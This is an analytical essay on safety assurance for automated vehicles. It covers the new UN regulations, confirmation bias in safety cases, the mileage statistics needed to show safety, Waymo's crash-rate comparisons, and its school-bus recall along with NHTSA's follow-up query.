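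The new UN regulation on automated driving systems requires a safety case, but it can't take effect before late December 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the regulation on 24 June, and UN regulations take effect at least six months after the participating countries receive notice.

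The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must document a safety case, run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after release. Draft guidance for both regulations, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers how to judge whether a simulation is credible. The United States hasn't joined the treaty behind the first regulation. It has joined the treaty behind the Global Technical Regulation, but would still have to write the rules into its own law.

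FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. The rules' effectiveness will depend partly on how critically authorities read the safety cases they receive.

### Confirmation bias

A safety case usually comes from the company that wants to use or sell the system. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes, as a natural concern when engineers build a case for their own system. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades,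 and treated the safety case as paperwork.

Outside reviewers are a good defence, but according to *Assurance 2.0* they usually take part only occasionally, and mostly near the end. It recommends that developers search for defeaters systematically throughout and document how they dealt with each one. Developers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is not safe. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. It classifies defeaters to help reviewers look for them.

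*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes dividing the work as a court does. The developer makes the strongest argument for safety, a critic makes the strongest argument against it, and their biases should roughly cancel out. For this to work with a driverless car, the critic would need access to the developer's logs and test data, and someone independent would have to judge the result.

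SMIRK's safety case contains an inconsistency that a critic might find. The team formally inspected its requirements and data specifications, and concluded from verification that the system met every requirement. One requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses the pedestrian at most once. With the monitor, it missed the pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of sequences, more than double the permitted 1%. But the table of results gives the limit as 3%, so the system appears to pass. One of the two figures may just be wrong, but the reviewers apparently overlooked the discrepancy. A critic could build a counter-case from this and the road worker, using only the evidence that Borg and colleagues published.

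Finding a missing requirement is harder, because no figure in the documents looks wrong. A critic of Uber's test programme would have had to talk to the operators, who could have described the jaywalkers they kept meeting. The critic could then have asked which requirement covered jaywalkers.

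## Waymo's driving record and its school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has a much longer driving record than Uber had before the Tempe crash, and most of its cars carry no one who could take over. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They crash much less often than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and the US road-safety regulator is investigating whether Waymo's fix worked.

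### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

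Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. If driverless cars really caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would cause about 43.6 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54.5 for human drivers, a difference of 10.9. Under Kalra and Paddock's test, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.645 times the square root of 43.6, which is also 10.9. Because of chance variation, a 5-billion-mile trial would therefore reach significance only about half the time. An 80% chance of success requires about 11 billion miles.

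Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before cars go on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. Waymo collected most of its evidence after release, while carrying passengers.

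### What Waymo has published

Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. Its count includes crashes that were another driver's fault. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, on the assumption that the human rate is known exactly.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
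|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (15 against an expected 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against an expected 169). A plausible reason is that a robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front but can do little to keep the car behind from hitting it.

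### Which human drivers to compare with

Unlike the mammograms in the Swedish trial, these journeys were not randomly assigned, so the result depends on how well the human benchmark matches Waymo's driving. Waymo's researchers calculate the benchmark from police crash reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most, because crash rates vary greatly by area. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

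The comparison is less precise than Quartz (2026) suggested when it described an earlier version as being with human drivers on "identical routes". The traffic counts are annual averages, so they can't be adjusted for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Analysts cited by Quartz also cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow.

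Another adjustment, for unreported crashes, favours Waymo. The researchers assume that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records and raise the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. They make no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. But Waymo's count of three serious-injury crashes could rise, because it needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and leaves a crash out of that category if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

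The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are. A parent deciding whether to send a child home by robotaxi might prefer a comparison with a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. In an insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the car made little difference.

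Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is harder to estimate. But even if their rate were half the average, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes than they do. This is strong evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets, although exactly how many fewer is uncertain. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it has to report its crashes to the regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

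### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. Even with no deaths, Waymo could barely show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

The national rate isn't a fair benchmark for Waymo because it covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles in the areas where it operates. Any fatal crashes it has classified are among the three in the table's first row.

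The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely. Waymo also cites a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal deaths that only a robotaxi would cause, just as human crash records wouldn't have led anyone to test for the Cruise taxi's failure in San Francisco.

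### Why the robotaxis drove past school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers generally have to wait. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A Waymo robotaxi came out of a side street to the right of a school bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop sign. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had probably been other incidents.

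| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives a software release dated 20 August |
| 22 September | First incident that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

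Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to the August release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had a feature to keep the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software would sometimes classify a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

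On this account, the car correctly perceived the bus and yielded, but then made a wrong prediction and a bad plan. The feature and the new prediction method caused the fault only in combination, so testing each separately might not have revealed it. The fix makes the car stay put for a school bus with its signals on, even if its software calculates that the car is in the way.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that this is the whole explanation. He points out that in many of the videos the robotaxi didn't visibly stop or even slow down, and that in at least one it stopped only when it was almost past the bus. These videos don't fit an explanation in which the car yielded and then decided to proceed. A failure to recognise the bus or its signals in time would fit them better, but only Waymo has the logs that could settle the question. Koopman also speculates that Waymo had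 moved towards end-to-end learning, in which one network handles both perception and planning. If so, even the logs might not show which of the two failed.

### Incidents after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses. By 24 November 2025, according to an email from NHTSA's Tanya Topka (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), the district had documented 19 incidents. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the district's incidents came in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By mid-January, the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. (Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, dates all of the 19 incidents after the update, but Waymo's recall report lists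 12 traffic citations for the fault by 14 November, before the update was complete.)

One of the January incidents had a different cause, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear morning in Austin, an empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out.

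The software correctly stopped the robotaxi and requested help, and a person made the mistake. But the software requested help only because it could not confirm something that the bus's lights and stop signs are designed to make obvious. The November fix, as Waymo described it, would not have helped, because it concerns what the car does once it detects that the signals are on. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

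On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Of the 24 incidents in Austin's figures up to January, at most about ten happened after the fix, so NHTSA must also know of later incidents or incidents elsewhere.

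Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Both statements can be true. If most of the later incidents occurred between November 2025 and March 2026, the first fix was inadequate and some later change worked.

The absence of citations would be strong evidence of improvement if it holds up. In autumn 2025, Waymo received 12 citations for this fault in about seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November would have brought over 30. However, a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or witness records it and the police issue one, so citations can fall without any change in how the cars drive. NHTSA could check the citation record against Waymo's own logs.

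### How a good average can hide a fault

None of the school-bus incidents that Waymo attributed to the fault led to a collision, so they don't appear in its crash figures. If a robotaxi had hit and injured a child beside a bus, those figures would have barely changed. Pedestrian injury crashes would have risen from seven to eight, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 93% to 91%.

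When Austin complained, Waymo answered that its cars have twelve times fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than human drivers. Koopman thinks this is irrelevant, because even a good driver has no right to pass a stopped school bus. He proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. A company could meet this standard at crossings and junctions and still fail it at school buses.

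This is a demanding standard, and regulators who applied it to every situation someone could name might keep a car off the road that would save many lives overall. It is more reasonable for school buses, because the law is clear, the children are vulnerable and waiting does little harm. According to Axios, Waymo also claimed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

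Per mile, Waymo's robotaxis in Austin were perhaps two to four times as likely as human-driven cars to be caught illegally passing a school bus. Koopman's comparison gives a ratio of about twelve because it counts violations per car. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars. The school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, which he puts at roughly 1 per 100 cars in the area. But Waymo's whole fleet of 2,000 to 3,000 cars drives two million miles a week, so each robotaxi covers about three to five times the distance of an average American car.

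Koopman also quotes an Austin police official who said that about 98% of drivers who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. He takes this as a sign that people learn from their tickets, but it isn't good evidence of that. If only about one car in a hundred gets a ticket in a given period, hardly any ticketed drivers would get a second even if they learned nothing from the first.

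A better reason to treat the robotaxis differently is that they share their software. When one human driver misunderstands the school-bus rule, other drivers don't pick up the mistake, but the August release put the same fault in the whole fleet within weeks. A fix can spread just as quickly, though it helps only if it works.

### Old miles and new software

The 271.3 million miles come from many software releases. Waymo defends combining them on the grounds that smaller samples give less certain results and that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' systems when studying features such as automatic emergency braking. Combining releases is sensible for estimating how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far, but it is less useful for judging the release now on the road.

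Waymo can prove little about rare harms from a single version's record. The August release, for example, was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles. Human drivers would have had about four crashes with serious injuries over that distance. If the release had none, Waymo could barely show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers in this respect, and even one such crash would rule that out. For deaths, 18 million miles is under 7% of the distance required. Minor injuries are common enough to reveal a large problem quickly, since human drivers would have had about 68 injury crashes over the same distance, compared with 12 at Waymo's usual rate.

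Miles driven by an earlier version of the car are still some evidence about a new version if the two are similar. Researchers reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to include an assessor's prior confidence, and later extended the method to cover changes in the car or its use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, one of those researchers warns that the result still depends heavily on that prior confidence.

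For Waymo, assurance has to come from the company's tests of each release and from its safety case. The August release contained the fault and still passed those tests. The recall report says the November fix went out after "successful validation", but the incidents continued. Koopman calls this a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. These failures at least weaken the claim that the tests would catch a fault in a specific situation, even one the engineers already know about.

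But Koopman's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that nobody can trust new releases to avoid crashes. In its first 71.1 million miles, Waymo had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million miles, it had about 46, or 0.23 per million. Some of the decline may come from changes in where the cars drive, but the rate probably would not have fallen by about half if new releases generally made crashes more likely.

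Waymo's published comparison is also limited to surface streets, so it provides no evidence about how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, the subject of Waymo's 2026 recalls.

### What evidence a fix needs

An engineer can often fix a fault in ordinary software by correcting a particular line of code, and can then show why the fault can't recur. Part of Waymo's fix may be like that, because engineers can write down and check a rule that keeps the car stopped while a school bus's signals are active. But the rule only works if the learned part of the system recognises the bus and its signals. Training that part on more examples can also make it worse in other situations, as happened with TaxiNet.

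The evidence should therefore be measured in encounters with school buses rather than miles. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. If each of Waymo's 200 cars in Austin met one stopped bus per school day, the fleet would have 3,000 encounters in three weeks. Stopped school buses are rare per mile driven, but a large fleet meets enough of them to test a fix far more quickly than it could measure a death rate.

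Those encounters would have to include the difficult ones. Stopping behind a bus on a narrow street does not establish that a robotaxi would stop when it meets a bus from a side road, as in Atlanta, or across several lanes of traffic, as in Austin in January. Waymo would also need to count the cases in which a remote worker gave the answer, since the rate of violations also depends on those workers. Koopman reports that Waymo and the school district collected data together on different light patterns and conditions. Those data could help train the system and choose test cases.

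While it collects this evidence, a company can keep its cars away from the situation. Koopman wanted Waymo to remove stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it had proved that it had solved the problem. Austin's school district similarly asked Waymo to halt driverless operations while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined. Koopman also suggests a less drastic measure: treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, whether or not its signals are on. The cars would sometimes hold up traffic unnecessarily, but they would not have to decide whether the lights were flashing, and the remote worker in Michigan would not have had a question to answer.

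### Self-certification in the United States

Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval for the August release or the fix. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, whereas in Europe an authority has to approve a new type of car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can test vehicles, investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but don't include a driving test for software, so a car can meet all of them and still drive past a stopped school bus.

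Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, fits this system poorly because many of the standards assume a human driver. The examination of the Cybercab in September 2026 raises two questions. The first is whether the car meets the standards as written, which engineers can mostly settle by inspecting and testing the equipment. The second is whether its cameras and neural networks can be trusted to drive, which a valid certificate doesn't establish.

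Under such a system, much depends on how quickly the regulator finds out about a fault and how thoroughly it checks the remedy. In the school-bus case, NHTSA opened its first investigation less than four weeks after the Atlanta incident, but it opened the query into the fix almost a year after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo argues, according to Wilson, that the recall process doesn't suit software that improves continuously. A process designed for faulty parts does fit awkwardly when every car has the new software before the company files the paperwork, but frequent updates also give the regulator more fixes to check. NHTSA could ask for the number of school-bus encounters and violations before and after each fix, which Waymo should be able to supply from its logs.
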